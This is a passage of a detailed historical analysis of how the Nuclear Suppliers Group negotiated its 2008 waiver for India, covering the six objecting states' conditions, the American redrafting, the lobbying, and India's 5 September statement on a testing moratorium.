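Critics in Austria thought their government was being too soft. *Finding a fix to the NSG's code of Omerta* (Varadarajan, 2008) describes Ulrike Lunacek, a Green member of parliament, protesting outside the meeting while two activists held a banner and three more listened. She accused the government of courting India to win its support for an Austrian seat on the UN Security Council. Lunacek was a political opponent speaking in an election season, and Varadarajan offered no evidence for her charge. If it was true, Austria had a reason to drop its objections.

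**New Zealand** was the most outspoken in public. Its prime minister, Helen Clark, said on 19 August that her government would like "more conditionalities around the agreement". The next day Phil Goff, the disarmament minister, gave the American ambassador five conditions, the fullest list left by any of the six states. U.S. Embassy Wellington's *New Zealand Has Conditions for US-India Deal* (2008) records them.

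Goff argued for fairness to countries that had given up nuclear programmes and signed the NPT. He said there was a risk of a double standard if India received the same benefits without meeting the same criteria. He accepted that India had been a "better nuclear citizen" than Pakistan. He also suspected that France and Russia might let commercial interests outweigh non-proliferation, and his conditions would make it harder for them to do so. He said New Zealand would be flexible, but it had "bottom lines" and would find the deal very hard to support without progress on its concerns.

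The embassy saw two other motives. Goff's Labour Party was well behind in the polls with an election approaching, and he was a likely successor to Clark if it lost. The embassy thought appearing soft on non-proliferation would be "political suicide" for him. Goff was also trade minister, and India's refusal to compromise in the recent Doha round of world trade talks had frustrated him.

Both points are the embassy's interpretation, and neither shows that Goff's concern was insincere. The embassy called non-proliferation a core policy for Labour, so the election gave him a reason to keep a position his party already had. His frustration over Doha may have affected his tone more than his list of conditions, since four of the five were close to what the Arms Control Association was already recommending.

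**Ireland** had been asking questions since July 2005. According to Rediff's *We are aware of N-deal's importance* (2008), Irish government sources said it was the first country to submit a list of questions when American officials briefed the members on the bilateral agreement in September 2007. Like New Zealand, Ireland belonged to the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that campaigned for nuclear disarmament. Varadarajan thought both countries were reluctant to drop the embargo because they still believed India could be persuaded to give up its nuclear weapons.

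During the meeting, an Irish foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Ireland had expressed "serious concerns" about the deal's effect on the non-proliferation regime and would propose amendments, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland cautious on nuclear trade deal for India*. She also acknowledged the deal's importance to the United States and India, and the "considerable support" for it. Her statements give no sign that an election or a trade dispute influenced Ireland's position, though a spokeswoman would be unlikely to mention either. That position had barely changed since October 2006, when the foreign minister, in a parliamentary answer, also did not threaten a veto.

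**Switzerland** warned the IAEA's board starkly about the deal on 1 August, but its officials had been milder in private. U.S. Embassy Bern reported that on 21 July Jean-Daniel Praz, the acting head of arms control at the foreign ministry, raised what he called technical questions. He asked how the IAEA could give assurances about fuel when no mechanism existed to supply it, and what India meant by the "corrective measures" in the safeguards agreement. Praz was not concerned that India would spread weapons technology to others.

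He also indicated that the Swiss decision on the safeguards agreement would probably depend on how much the initiative mattered to relations with India and the United States. None of the other five governments admitted as much to an American diplomat in the leaked cables. His remark matches the embassy's 2006 forecast that Switzerland would eventually go with the consensus. The Swiss still joined the other five in August. They could ask for conditions without much harm to relations with Washington as long as they did not have to insist on them.

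Norway's position is the least documented of the six. U.S. Embassy Oslo's *Norway Skeptical About India Nuclear Deal* (2006) reported Norwegian doubts in March 2006, and American diplomats found the same doubts in August of that year. Bronebakk, a senior foreign ministry official, accepted that nuclear power might be part of India's energy strategy, but he was worried about the future of the NPT, the deal's timeline and the separation of India's civil plants from its military ones, according to U.S. Embassy Oslo's *Norwegians Want Answers Before Deciding an NSG Position* (2006). The embassy said Indian newspaper reports that Norway approved of the deal were misleading. The joint statement is the best evidence that Norway still held these doubts at the Vienna meeting two years later.

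**The Netherlands** had a larger stake in uranium enrichment, one of the disputed technologies, than the other five states. It saw itself as a pioneer in the field, and had asked to join the NSG in the 1970s because the group's restrictions would affect it. In late 2007 the foreign minister told parliament, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), that the American agreement with India explicitly excluded enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology that could help the Indian weapons programme. The American draft of August 2008 contained no such exclusion for the other suppliers.

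The Dutch foreign minister explained his government's conduct to parliament in a letter dated three days after the waiver, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2008). He wrote that the Dutch had been "constructive but critical" because the agreement would help India meet its growing energy needs and bring it closer to the non-proliferation system. He was defending a decision already taken, and had reason to stress the advantages. Some members of parliament had wanted him to be tougher, and in September they asked whether he was prepared to block a provision they objected to (Tweede Kamer, 2008). The letter was his answer, and it came too late for him to block the provision.

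### What the conditions would have done

The most important demand was for an automatic end to trade if India conducted a nuclear test. Goff wanted the sanctions in the Hyde Act to apply to every NSG member. The American draft left the decision to stop trade to the consultations in paragraph 16, and Varadarajan (2008) pointed out in *New NSG draft has small but significant changes* that a major supplier such as Russia could block that decision. Under an automatic clause, trade would have stopped at once, and a supplier that wanted to resume it would have needed the agreement of all the others.

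According to *Conditions mooted for Indian nuclear waiver* (Varadarajan, 2008), some members wanted immediate termination, while others would have accepted a more explicit consultation process than paragraph 16 provided. The second proposal was much weaker because it would have guaranteed a discussion without deciding its outcome.

Varadarajan (2008) reported after the waiver, in *Thirty words that saved the day*, that automatic termination was a "killer" for India and that Russia and France also opposed it because they did not want a committee to force such a decision on them. Even if India had compromised, the six would still have had to persuade Russia and France, two of the largest suppliers.

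Bano adds that the like-minded states wanted a legally binding moratorium. The Arms Control Association was asking for one, but neither Goff's five conditions nor Varadarajan's account of the meeting includes it. One diplomat told Varadarajan that nobody seriously expected India to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty as a precondition. In a statement on 26 August, *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (New Zealand Government, 2008), Goff confirmed that New Zealand's proposals did not require India to join either that treaty or the NPT.

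Goff also wanted to make the Additional Protocol a condition of supply. India had promised in July 2005 to sign one but had not finished negotiating it. The American draft would have let members start selling as soon as the group adopted the waiver, regardless of what happened to the protocol. Goff's condition would have made them wait, but for India this would have meant little more than a delay if it intended to keep its promise. The condition would also have addressed a question Austria's Alexander Kmentt had asked in 2005 about what would stop India from taking the benefits first.

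India objected to any such condition in the text. At the start of August, officials travelling with Singh said the waiver should not reflect any country's non-proliferation concerns, according to Business Standard's *India to now press for changes in NSG draft* (2008).

The proposed bar on enrichment and reprocessing exports would have been stricter than the group's rules for other buyers, which only called for restraint. The members had been trying for four years to agree on stricter criteria. One was NPT membership, so an agreement at their May plenary would have excluded India without naming it, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2008), a Washington research institute, published three days before the meeting. The talks had stalled, partly because the prospect of a revival in nuclear power had made some countries reluctant to limit their options. Canada, South Africa and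 Ukraine had a new or renewed interest in enrichment.

The institute asked how members could restrict such sales to other countries if they could not restrict them to one that had never signed the NPT. As a compromise, some delegations proposed excluding these technologies from the waiver until the group had finished revising its general rules. That would have given India a reason to want the revision completed, but other members could have postponed the revision indefinitely. India would not accept a ban that applied to it alone. Argentina and Brazil also defended access to the technology, and in September the members settled for repeating their existing request for restraint.

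Goff's next condition was a review of India's conduct, perhaps every two years. Because the group decided by consensus, the strength of the review would have depended on what members had to agree on. Any one of the six could have ended the waiver after two years if all members had to agree that India still qualified, but a single supplier friendly to India could have kept it in force if they had to agree that India no longer qualified. The American embassy recorded only that Goff wanted "a review and reporting mechanism". Arms Control Today described a proposal closer to the first, stricter arrangement, under which India would have to meet certain standards of behaviour to remain eligible for trade. Some governments opposed any collective review because they preferred to judge India's record themselves.

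Goff's fifth and last condition was that every supplier should have the right to take back the fuel and equipment it had sold if India ended its safeguards agreement on its own. He raised this because the agreement's preamble refers to "corrective measures" that India might take if foreign fuel supplies stopped. An IAEA source told Arms Control Today that a preamble creates "no rights or obligations", but India and the agency never published a common interpretation. If India had treated those measures as a right to end safeguards, Goff's condition would have let suppliers reclaim the fuel that India had stockpiled against a cut-off.

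Some members also wanted the waiver to restate the group's wish that every country join the NPT. This would have had no practical effect on trade, and diplomats told Varadarajan they could not understand why India objected, since India was not a member of the group and could not be bound by its statement of principle. India had already made the Americans remove similar language from their draft. One NSG official expected the members to drop the demand if the United States reported that India would not agree.

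Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, summed up his government's position as "we cannot accept prescriptive conditionalities". India had not always been so firm in private. Caroline Forsyth, a senior New Zealand official, told the American embassy that Goff had put his five points to a visiting Indian delegation and that none of its members objected to having to address them in Vienna. She may have mistaken politeness for flexibility, but her account helps explain why New Zealand thought it had room to negotiate.

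### The meeting of 21 and 22 August

The NSG's members met on 21 August at Japan's mission in Vienna. A later account puts the meeting on 28 and 29 August, but the six objecting states dated their statement 21/22 August, and news agencies reported the talks from Vienna on those days.

India was not a member and could not attend the meeting, but it sent a strong delegation to Vienna, including Foreign Secretary Shiv Shankar Menon, Singh's envoy Shyam Saran and officials from the Department of Atomic Energy and the prime minister's office. The group broke off shortly after 11 that morning so that delegates could hear Menon speak half an hour later in the IAEA's boardroom, in a neighbouring building. Diplomats from one country that strongly favoured the waiver arrived after Menon had finished and asked Varadarajan whether India might eventually sign the NPT, not knowing, three years into the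 negotiation, why India considered that out of the question.

By the end of the first day governments had proposed more than 50 amendments, according to reports that reached Arms Control Today. Goff put the number at "around 50" in his statement of 26 August. That was a lot for a five-paragraph text, though several governments may have proposed similar changes. Estimates of how many countries were involved vary more. The Arms Control Association's editorial refers to more than 20 states. *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate* (Kimball 2008), which the association published on 3 September, counts "15 plus" that wanted meaningful restrictions. The association was campaigning against the draft and had an interest in a high number. But even 15 is more than twice the six objecting states, and Goff also said that many countries "big and small"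 had expressed similar views.

A diplomat told Varadarajan that many of these governments worried they would be unable to do anything if India broke the promises it was making to get the waiver. The American delegation replied on Friday that it was confident it could produce a new draft that would respect both the members' concerns and India's limits, but it did not explain how. India had rejected virtually all the ideas under discussion, and Varadarajan doubted that Singh, with his narrow majority, had any concessions left to make.

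The meeting ended that day without agreement. According to the official statement, governments had "exchanged views in a constructive manner" and would meet again in the near future (AFP, *Nuclear suppliers fail to reach consensus on US-India deal*, 2008). John Rood, who led the American delegation, told reporters he was "very optimistic". Daryl Kimball expected Washington and New Delhi to rework the text until it was meaningless and then force a decision at the next meeting.

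Indian officials partly blamed the Americans. India had sent delegations to every NSG capital before the meeting, and as the talks stalled, its officials concluded that the United States had not worked as hard to persuade its own allies. The leaked cables show American embassies lobbying for the waiver in mid-August, but mostly by talking to officials, who could rarely do more than promise not to obstruct it.

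Almost everything else known about the two days comes from diplomats whom reporters stopped outside the Japanese mission. Varadarajan noticed that diplomats from countries without strong views were the most willing to talk. A junior official from a country that firmly opposed the draft was about to speak to him when a senior colleague led the official away. The surviving accounts may therefore make the mood sound milder than it was.

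The anonymous diplomats agree with the six's own statement about the critics' intentions, though. A western European diplomat said that none of the countries raising objections was saying "No, we should not be doing this for India". They wanted some acknowledgement of their commitment to the NPT and to non-proliferation. The diplomat knew that some of the demands would make the deal unacceptable to India, but did not think "that is where anyone wants this process to end up". The members planned to reconvene on 4 September, which left the Americans less than two weeks to produce a new draft.

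## The second draft and the lobbying of capitals, 23 August to 4 September 2008

To produce the draft it had promised in Vienna, the American delegation had to press India to accept amendments and the objecting governments to ask for fewer. India could not propose text itself, so it had to ask the United States to put forward any wording it wanted.

### The redrafting

The Americans gave India a revised draft on Thursday 28 August, according to *India studying revised NSG draft* (Varadarajan, 2008). M.K. Narayanan, Singh's national security adviser, led the team that studied it. The team included Anil Kakodkar and two officials who had negotiated with the Americans since 2005. Varadarajan (2008) reported in *India, U.S. agree on amended NSG draft waiver* that the two governments agreed on a text late on Friday after 24 hours of talks. The group's members received it the next day.

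Varadarajan later wrote that a small group of Indian officials had withstood "the heat of a pressure cooker" to keep out "killer amendments" that the United States was insisting on. This is the Indian side's version, and it flatters the negotiators, but a Reuters report of 29 August, carried by Dawn, supports it. Unnamed diplomats told Reuters that Ambassador David Mulford had said the talks with India on amendments were in serious difficulty.

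Varadarajan did not list the amendments, but he used the same word, "killer", for automatic termination of trade after a test. In a television interview on the Friday evening, Narayanan said that "testing is a word that we find difficult to adjust with". He also described a periodic review of the waiver as "uncalled for" and objected to a ban on enrichment and reprocessing exports that singled India out. He said that if a country did not want to sell those technologies, India would take that into account in its dealings with it. He was more relaxed about a separate statement by the NSG's chair recording members' concerns, provided it did not affect the waiver.

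The tight schedule probably helped India hold out. The Bush administration wanted to send its bilateral agreement to Congress on 8 September, and a European diplomat warned that the NSG meeting might slip by a week unless members had the draft by Saturday. Indian officials said they cared more about getting a sound text than about getting it quickly.

European diplomats told Varadarajan that the objecting governments had meanwhile more or less stopped insisting on language about India's future adherence to the NPT or the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The six still wanted an Indian nuclear test to have consequences, and on Friday morning they handed over a "compromise formula". One of their diplomats thought it "ought to satisfy India and us" but would not describe it. When Varadarajan asked whether the six might accept purely cosmetic changes, a diplomat from the group answered "why not?"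 and said that the NSG was not the only place to express strong views. He could not speak for six governments, but if American or Indian officials were hearing the same thing, they had little reason to offer more than cosmetic changes.

Some of the apparent softening was not new. The IDSA, a research institute in New Delhi, counted New Zealand among the countries that had clarified their positions after the first meeting. It cited Phil Goff's assurance of 26 August about the two treaties, but neither had been among his five conditions. The institute's other example was Japan, whose chief cabinet secretary had praised Indian nuclear power as a way to help control global warming.

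### What changed in the text

The Arms Control Association obtained the new draft and published it on 3 September. James Acton, a physicist who works on non-proliferation, set it word for word against the August text in Arms Control Wonk's *NSG Exemption (Take 2)* (2008). The main changes were these:

| Subject | August draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| The NPT | Members want the widest possible implementation of its objectives | Members want the widest possible implementation of its "provisions and objectives" |
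| India's standing | A "contributing partner" in the non-proliferation regime | No such description |
| Link between India's commitments and the waiver | "In view of the above" | "Based on the commitments and actions mentioned above" |
| Information on sales | No provision | Members notify one another at each plenary of approved trigger-list transfers to India, and may share details of their bilateral agreements |
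| Consultation | On how the guidelines are working | On how the waiver is working; if any member thinks circumstances require consultations, all act under paragraph 16 |
| Later changes to the guidelines | The chair reviews them with all countries that follow the guidelines from outside, and invites comments | The chair reviews them with India and reports to the plenary, with no invitation to comment |

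The Americans also took out a sentence on the world's need for clean energy and changed the members' stated aim from seeking to "limit" the further spread of nuclear weapons to seeking to "avert" it.

Varadarajan regarded the new reference to the NPT's provisions as a concession by India, since those provisions separate nuclear-weapon states from the rest. It was a concession only in principle, because the phrase was in a list of the members' own aims and did not oblige India to do anything.

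The words "based on" tied the waiver more closely to India's promises, but sales still did not depend on India keeping those promises, as they would have under the March 2006 draft.

Kimball dismissed the paragraphs on information and consultation as cosmetic, because members could already do both. He was largely right, since the August draft had left paragraph 16 in force. But paragraph 16 deals with suspected violations, and the new wording slightly lowered that threshold by letting a member ask for consultations if it thought circumstances required them. Varadarajan judged the changes "neither cosmetic nor dramatic" and noticed that several governments had stopped criticising the draft. The altered tone may have been enough for those governments, but the new draft did not change what suppliers could sell to India, and it did not require them to stop selling.

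A diplomat from one of the objecting countries called the draft "a very disappointing text" on testing, sensitive technology and review, the three issues that mattered most to his government (Varadarajan 2008, *NSG meets amidst rumblings of uncertainty*). The draft also omitted two of Goff's other conditions. It noted India's commitment to sign an Additional Protocol but did not make suppliers wait for it, and it gave them no collective right to reclaim fuel if India ended its safeguards agreement.

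The United States and India had hoped that dissatisfied members would accept a chair's statement instead. One diplomat said that a version was already circulating when India asked for it to be withdrawn, although Narayanan had seemed open to the idea a few days earlier. The critics did not want a statement either, and the same diplomat said that his side wanted "an unambiguous, clear waiver in one text".

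The Americans had a better argument on enrichment and reprocessing. The Arms Control Association reported that many expected the group to limit such exports to NPT members in its general rules, which helped the United States dissuade other governments from insisting on a ban in the waiver. Those governments were relying on talks about the general rules that had stalled.

### Pressure on ministers and ambassadors

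India had started its main round of visits in July. Its foreign ministry gave the American embassy a list of ten senior envoys bound for 54 capitals, and some of the envoys left within hours of Singh's victory in the confidence vote on 22 July. U.S. Embassy New Delhi's *India Dispatches Envoys to 54 Capitals, Embassy Hosts 41 NSG Member Representatives* (2008) lists Shiv Shankar Menon for Austria and Switzerland, Shyam Saran for Ireland and New Zealand, and the science minister, Kapil Sibal, for the Netherlands. Norway is not on the list, although Indian officials later claimed to have sent delegations to every NSG capital.

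Saran met Ireland's prime minister and foreign minister on 23 July. The same day, the Americans gave a lunch in New Delhi for 41 representatives of NSG members. The deputy head of the Irish embassy said there that his country felt "a paternal attachment" to the NPT, and that it disliked the accelerated timetable but would not deliberately delay the process. Several guests hoped that India sincerely meant to address their concerns. A Danish diplomat asked whether the Hyde Act's requirements would apply to Russia and France if the waiver did not mention them. The second draft did not answer that question.

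Pakistan also lobbied against the waiver. According to a leaked cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, a representative of its embassy in Ankara had told a Turkish official that Pakistan strongly opposed any exception giving India access to sensitive dual-use technology. Germany urged India to reassure the group's members by publicly stating its non-proliferation policy.

American diplomats argued that India might give up the deal. The embassy's cable, reproduced in Scoop's *NZ has conditions for US-India deal* (2008), records that the ambassador to New Zealand told Goff on 20 August there was a "very real possibility" of India shelving it if the NSG's demands proved too difficult politically. The warning had some basis, since Indian officials had been saying the same in public, but Goff still presented his five conditions at that meeting.

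After the first Vienna meeting, Mulford used the argument more forcefully. On 28 August, the day India received the revised draft, he called in the six governments' envoys in New Delhi. According to the diplomats who spoke to Reuters, he told them that Washington was shocked by the outcome in Vienna, that India felt betrayed and that the effort might break down. He complained that "non-proliferation bureaucrats" in Vienna seemed out of touch with their political leaders. He said there would be no agreement if they held out for "the gold standard of non-proliferation", and asked the six governments to make a "strategic and political choice" instead.

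Mulford was in effect asking the envoys to go over the heads of their own disarmament officials, who knew the issue best and had raised most of the objections. Foreign ministers and prime ministers also had to consider trade with India and relations with the United States, as American diplomats had seen in Switzerland in 2006.

The evidence for what Mulford said is weaker than for the conversation with Goff, because it comes from unnamed diplomats, apparently from the countries being lobbied, who had an interest in showing that they were under pressure. A diplomat from one of the six countries told Varadarajan, more mildly, that Mulford had "consulted" the ambassadors and that the "real talking" was going on in Washington, Vienna and their own capitals. Neither Reuters nor the Wellington cable reports a threat to punish a government that refused. The Americans described the loss of the deal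 as the consequence of refusal, though a small country could infer that India and the United States would remember who had caused it.

The Americans also sent a higher-ranking delegation to the September meeting. According to Kessler's *In Secret Letter, Tough* (2008), Condoleezza Rice sent William Burns along with John Rood, and she telephoned foreign officials herself during the meeting.

### The State Department's answers to Congress

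On 2 September, two days before the members reconvened, Howard Berman published a 26-page letter that the State Department had asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to keep confidential. The department had sent it on 16 January 2008 to the committee's chairman at the time, Tom Lantos, in reply to 45 questions that the committee had asked in October 2007 about the bilateral agreement with India. American critics thought that the administration feared the effect that publishing the letter would have in India, where the deal was already in trouble.

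The most sensitive answers concerned fuel. The United States had promised to help India if its supplies failed, and the department explained that this covered failures that were not India's fault, such as those caused by a trade war, a disrupted market or an American company's inability to deliver. *US would stop nuke trade if India tests bomb* (Klug, 2008) quotes the letter as saying that the assurances were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". They were presidential commitments, subject to American law and not legally binding on the United States.

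According to *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* (Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball, 2008), the State Department told Congress that if India tested a nuclear device, the United States had the right to stop all cooperation as soon as it gave notice of termination, and to ask for the return of what it had supplied, including fresh fuel. The bilateral agreement does not mention testing as a ground for termination, and Indian officials had understood it to provide a year's delay before termination took effect. The department also said that the United States would not sell India dual-use goods for enrichment or reprocessing, and had no plans to amend the agreement to allow sales of enrichment or reprocessing plants.

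In India the letter embarrassed Singh. In *Bush administration's answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal*, an attack on the deal, the strategic studies professor Chellaney (2008) compared the letter with Singh's statements to parliament. Singh had said in July that nothing in the agreements prevented India from testing again. This was compatible with the letter, since India could be free to test and the United States free to stop trading if it did. The letter was harder to reconcile with his August 2007 statement that the bilateral agreement fully reflected detailed American assurances of fuel for the "uninterrupted operation" of India's reactors.

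Senior Indian officials urged the government to contest the most damaging interpretations, according to Varadarajan (2008). The government said little because it did not want to disrupt an American-led campaign for the waiver. It replied publicly that it hoped for a waiver and had a unilateral moratorium on testing. Any further concession in Vienna had nevertheless become politically riskier, since Singh's opponents were already accusing him of misleading parliament.

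Berman's spokeswoman said he wanted his colleagues to have the relevant information before they voted. Her explanation is plausible. The administration hoped to send Congress the agreement within a week, and Berman later voted for it and described himself in *Remarks on the House Floor of Chairman Berman* as a strong advocate of nuclear cooperation with India. He also had a reason to want the NSG to see the letter. In August he had told Rice that a waiver weaker than the Hyde Act would put American companies at a "severe competitive disadvantage", according to the Financial Times' *Bush warned on risks to India nuclear deal* (2008). If India tested a nuclear device, American companies would have to stop selling unless the president intervened, while their foreign competitors might keep selling.

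The objecting governments saw at once that they could use the letter. On the eve of the meeting, a diplomat asked Varadarajan why the NSG should settle for less "when Washington is clear about its own benchmarks". Another found the letter reassuring about American policy but noted that it applied only to the United States, and he wanted Russia and France held to the same understandings. Squassoni and her co-authors drew the same conclusion and called for the NSG to end trade and require the return of unused fuel after any Indian test. The Carnegie Endowment urged the group to reject "half measures, such as required consultations", which the second draft offered.

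### The session of 4 September

The members met again in Vienna on Thursday morning to consider the revised American draft. Diplomats from the objecting countries had expected another inconclusive meeting, after which India would have to make more concessions. One said their minimum demand was to tie the waiver to India's moratorium on nuclear testing. Another warned that consultations after a test might well lead to no action, because the group decides by consensus. A diplomat from a former Soviet-bloc country that supported India said his side would press the group to adopt the text unchanged, but that the United States had to wage "the main battle".

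When the session opened, New Zealand, Ireland and other countries quoted the State Department's answers and asked why the NSG should accept anything weaker. Members demanded changes to the draft throughout the first day, according to a news agency report carried by Rediff, *No easy sailing for India at NSG* (2008). But a growing number of governments said they were ready to adopt the draft, and Germany, as chair, was helpful to India.

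The Indian delegation was outside the room and depended on the Americans for much of its news. Close to midnight, Varadarajan found senior members of the delegation in a mood of "gloom and foreboding". The Americans had told them that the going was "tough to impossible" and suggested that they be ready to compromise, so the Indians began preparing for another fight over the text. The American report may have been accurate, but the Americans also had an interest in getting India to give ground. One senior official said that if matters got out of hand, India's only option would be to "do a 'Kamal Nath'", a reference to the Indian commerce minister who had rejected American proposals at the world trade talks in Geneva that July.

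## India's statement on testing and the clause that tied it to the waiver

On the morning of Friday 5 September, the Indian government issued a short statement on disarmament and non-proliferation in the name of Pranab Mukherjee, the external affairs minister, and sent it to the NSG. Rediff's *We remain committed to a voluntary moratorium on N-testing* (2008) carried the full text at 14:18 Indian time (10:48 in Vienna). Anupam Srivastava of the University of Georgia says the statement was released before the members resumed at 9 a.m., though he also misdates the August meeting (Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*). Either way, the members had the statement for most of what they expected to be their last day.

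### The German suggestion

The idea for the statement came from Viktor Elbling of the German foreign ministry, according to Varadarajan. Varadarajan's article of 9 September, the fullest account of how the members settled the text, draws mainly on German and Indian officials, nearly all unnamed. Germany chaired the NSG and had been asking India for at least a month to set out its non-proliferation policy in a single declaration. A senior German official told Varadarajan before the August meeting that other members would welcome one. The Indian embassy in Berlin and the foreign ministry in New Delhi both thought the idea helpful. In mid-August Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Germany's foreign minister, raised it directly with Mukherjee.

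India hesitated, because a declaration made for the NSG's benefit could look like a condition of the waiver. In late August it tried out the idea with a letter to Steinmeier alone. German officials said the letter had deeply impressed their government, which proposed that India send something similar to all 45 members. India's foreign secretary, Shiv Shankar Menon, worked on the draft.

The Dutch also claimed some of the credit. Their foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen, told parliament that after the August meeting he had told India a political statement would help the NSG reach a decision, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs letter of 9 September. He had asked for clear commitments on export controls, keeping nuclear goods out of military use, not testing, and a treaty to end the production of bomb material, and had passed the same proposal to the Americans. This is consistent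 with the German account, since the Germans had raised the idea before the August meeting and Verhagen did not say he was the first to think of it. Both governments had reason to stress their own part, but two separate requests make it more likely that India knew what kind of statement would be useful.

A declaration suited India better than the chair's statement, which India had asked the Americans to drop a few days earlier. India could write the declaration without negotiating its wording with 45 governments. But it still worried about how the members might use the document, and it conveyed reservations about their appending it to the waiver, since they could then have treated each sentence as part of the bargain.

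### What Mukherjee promised

Much of the official *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) concerns other countries' weapons. Mukherjee began with India's support for abolishing nuclear weapons everywhere and recalled the plan that Rajiv Gandhi, then prime minister, had put to the United Nations in 1988. He also described a working paper, recently submitted to the General Assembly, in which India called for one treaty against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons and another to ban and destroy them within a fixed period.

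Indian officials saw a practical use for this passage. One of them told Varadarajan that if a member ever questioned whether India was keeping its commitments, India could ask why that member was not supporting its disarmament proposals. This reply would have been weak against Ireland and New Zealand, perhaps the members most likely to raise the question, because both were already campaigning for disarmament. It would have been more awkward for the United States, Russia, France and Britain, the four governments that had worked hardest for the waiver.

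About halfway through the statement, Mukherjee said, "We remain committed to a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing." He added that India did not subscribe to any arms race, that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons, and that it had always tempered its "strategic autonomy" with a sense of global responsibility. He did not say how long the moratorium would last or what suppliers could expect if India ended it. He also did not mention the NPT or the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

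Mukherjee then went through most of the promises India had made to the United States in July 2005. India would work for a verifiable treaty ending the production of bomb material. It had passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005 and had committed itself to the guidelines of the NSG and of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports. It was working with the IAEA towards "early conclusion" of an Additional Protocol, but he gave no date.

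Mukherjee promised that India would not be a source of proliferation of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and said that India supported efforts to keep it from states that did not have it. The promise covered India's exports, whereas the six objecting states had asked for a ban on selling the technology to India. Since India already had it, Mukherjee's statement did not limit what India could buy.

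Mukherjee also said in the statement that India was interested in becoming a supplier itself, particularly of fuel based on thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into fissile uranium. He expressed interest in international fuel banks, reserves that a country could draw on if its usual supplier cut it off. He noted that these would "also benefit India", which had worried about such a cut-off throughout the negotiation.

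### How little of it was new

India had adopted the moratorium after its tests of May 1998, and Disarmament Diplomacy, a British arms-control journal, described Mukherjee as reaffirming it. Singh had repeated the promise to Bush in July 2005, and all the American drafts mentioned it. It appears in paragraph 2(g) of Kimball's copy of the August draft.

The same was true of most of the other promises. Paragraph 2 of the second draft, which Outlook India's *The New US Proposal* reproduces, lists seven items, and Mukherjee restated at least the substance of six. He mentioned the remaining item, the plan to separate civil plants from military ones, only indirectly, by referring to safeguards on India's civil facilities. He also went beyond the list by discussing disarmament, the first use of nuclear weapons and India's ambitions as a supplier, but none of this answered the six states' demands.

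Critics noticed at once that India's statement contained little new on testing. Jeffrey Lewis, who ran the blog Arms Control Wonk, considered the passage on testing "not much beyond the standard boilerplate" (Lewis (2008), in *India Gets NSG Waiver*). The Arms Control Association also described the statement as repeating earlier positions.

India had made these promises to the United States in July 2005 and had since tried to keep them from becoming obligations to the whole NSG. But on 5 September its foreign minister formally repeated them to all 45 member governments as they met to decide whether to rely on them. This did not legally bind India, but it would make a later test more embarrassing, because India could no longer tell members such as Ireland or the Netherlands that it had promised them nothing.

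India had reason to offer no more than a voluntary moratorium, which left it free to test again. According to Srivastava, it wanted that option in case China, Pakistan or the United States resumed testing, because it had tested some of its weapon designs only once, in 1998. If it did test, it was prepared to explain itself to the Americans and the NSG and let them decide whether to end cooperation.

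### Why the six still wanted a link

John Rood, head of the American delegation, quickly told reporters that the statement had generated "new momentum". In Washington, the State Department's deputy spokesman, Robert Wood, said that the NSG's representatives had welcomed it, according to Rediff's *India's statement has given a positive momentum* (2008). Both men wanted a decision that day, which gave them reason to sound hopeful, but Varadarajan also described the statement's effect as dramatic and reported that all six objecting states welcomed it.

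The six still insisted on making the waiver conditional on India's commitments. India could withdraw a unilateral declaration at any time, but the NSG could withdraw a waiver only by consensus. The second draft based the waiver on India's steps but did not say what would happen to the waiver if India later abandoned one of them.

The Carnegie Endowment had argued in August that if India was serious about its moratorium, it should not object to a condition that trade would stop after a test. This does not quite follow, because a government can fully intend to keep a promise and still refuse to be bound by it when it cannot foresee what its neighbours will do. India was in that position if Srivastava is correct about its reasons. But a test provoked by China or Pakistan was also the case in which the six had most reason to want a rule in advance. Carnegie's stronger point was that a country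 inside the NPT would break the treaty if it tested, while India had no such obligation, so the suppliers could create one only through the waiver.

The six also pressed for a reference to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States resisted, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs letter. Verhagen did not mention Indian resistance, but India had not signed the treaty and is very unlikely to have wanted the reference either. The six had reportedly stopped asking for language about India joining the treaty, but they could still have wanted the text to mention it.

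By Friday evening the remaining dispute was over automatic termination, which India, Russia and France all rejected. The six would not give way, and the Indian delegation grew gloomy again. According to Varadarajan, the Norwegians, the Dutch and others then suggested that the waiver refer to Mukherjee's statement in the opening words of paragraph 3, which permits trade with India. India was wary at first but eventually agreed on wording with the United States and the six.

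Verhagen also told parliament that the members had made the link at the request of the Netherlands, with Norway's support. His letter has the same date as Varadarajan's article, so neither is likely to have relied on the other. This part of the story is therefore better supported than most of what reporters learned about the closed meeting.

### The new opening of paragraph 3

The members added fewer than twenty words to the second draft's opening. The table compares it with the August draft and the text the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) adopted.

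| Part of the opening | August draft | Second draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the decision | "In view of the above" | "Based on the commitments and actions" listed in paragraph 2 | The same |
| Mukherjee's statement | No reference | No reference | "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008" |
| Members' own views | No reference | No reference | "without prejudice to national positions thereon" |
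| What members undertake | They "have adopted" the policy | They "have adopted" the policy | They "have adopted and will implement" the policy |

The reference to 5 September respected India's reservation in form, because the members did not append the statement, quote it or name Mukherjee. But they put its date in the sentence on which the exemption depends, so anyone who wants to know what India had reiterated has to look up the statement.

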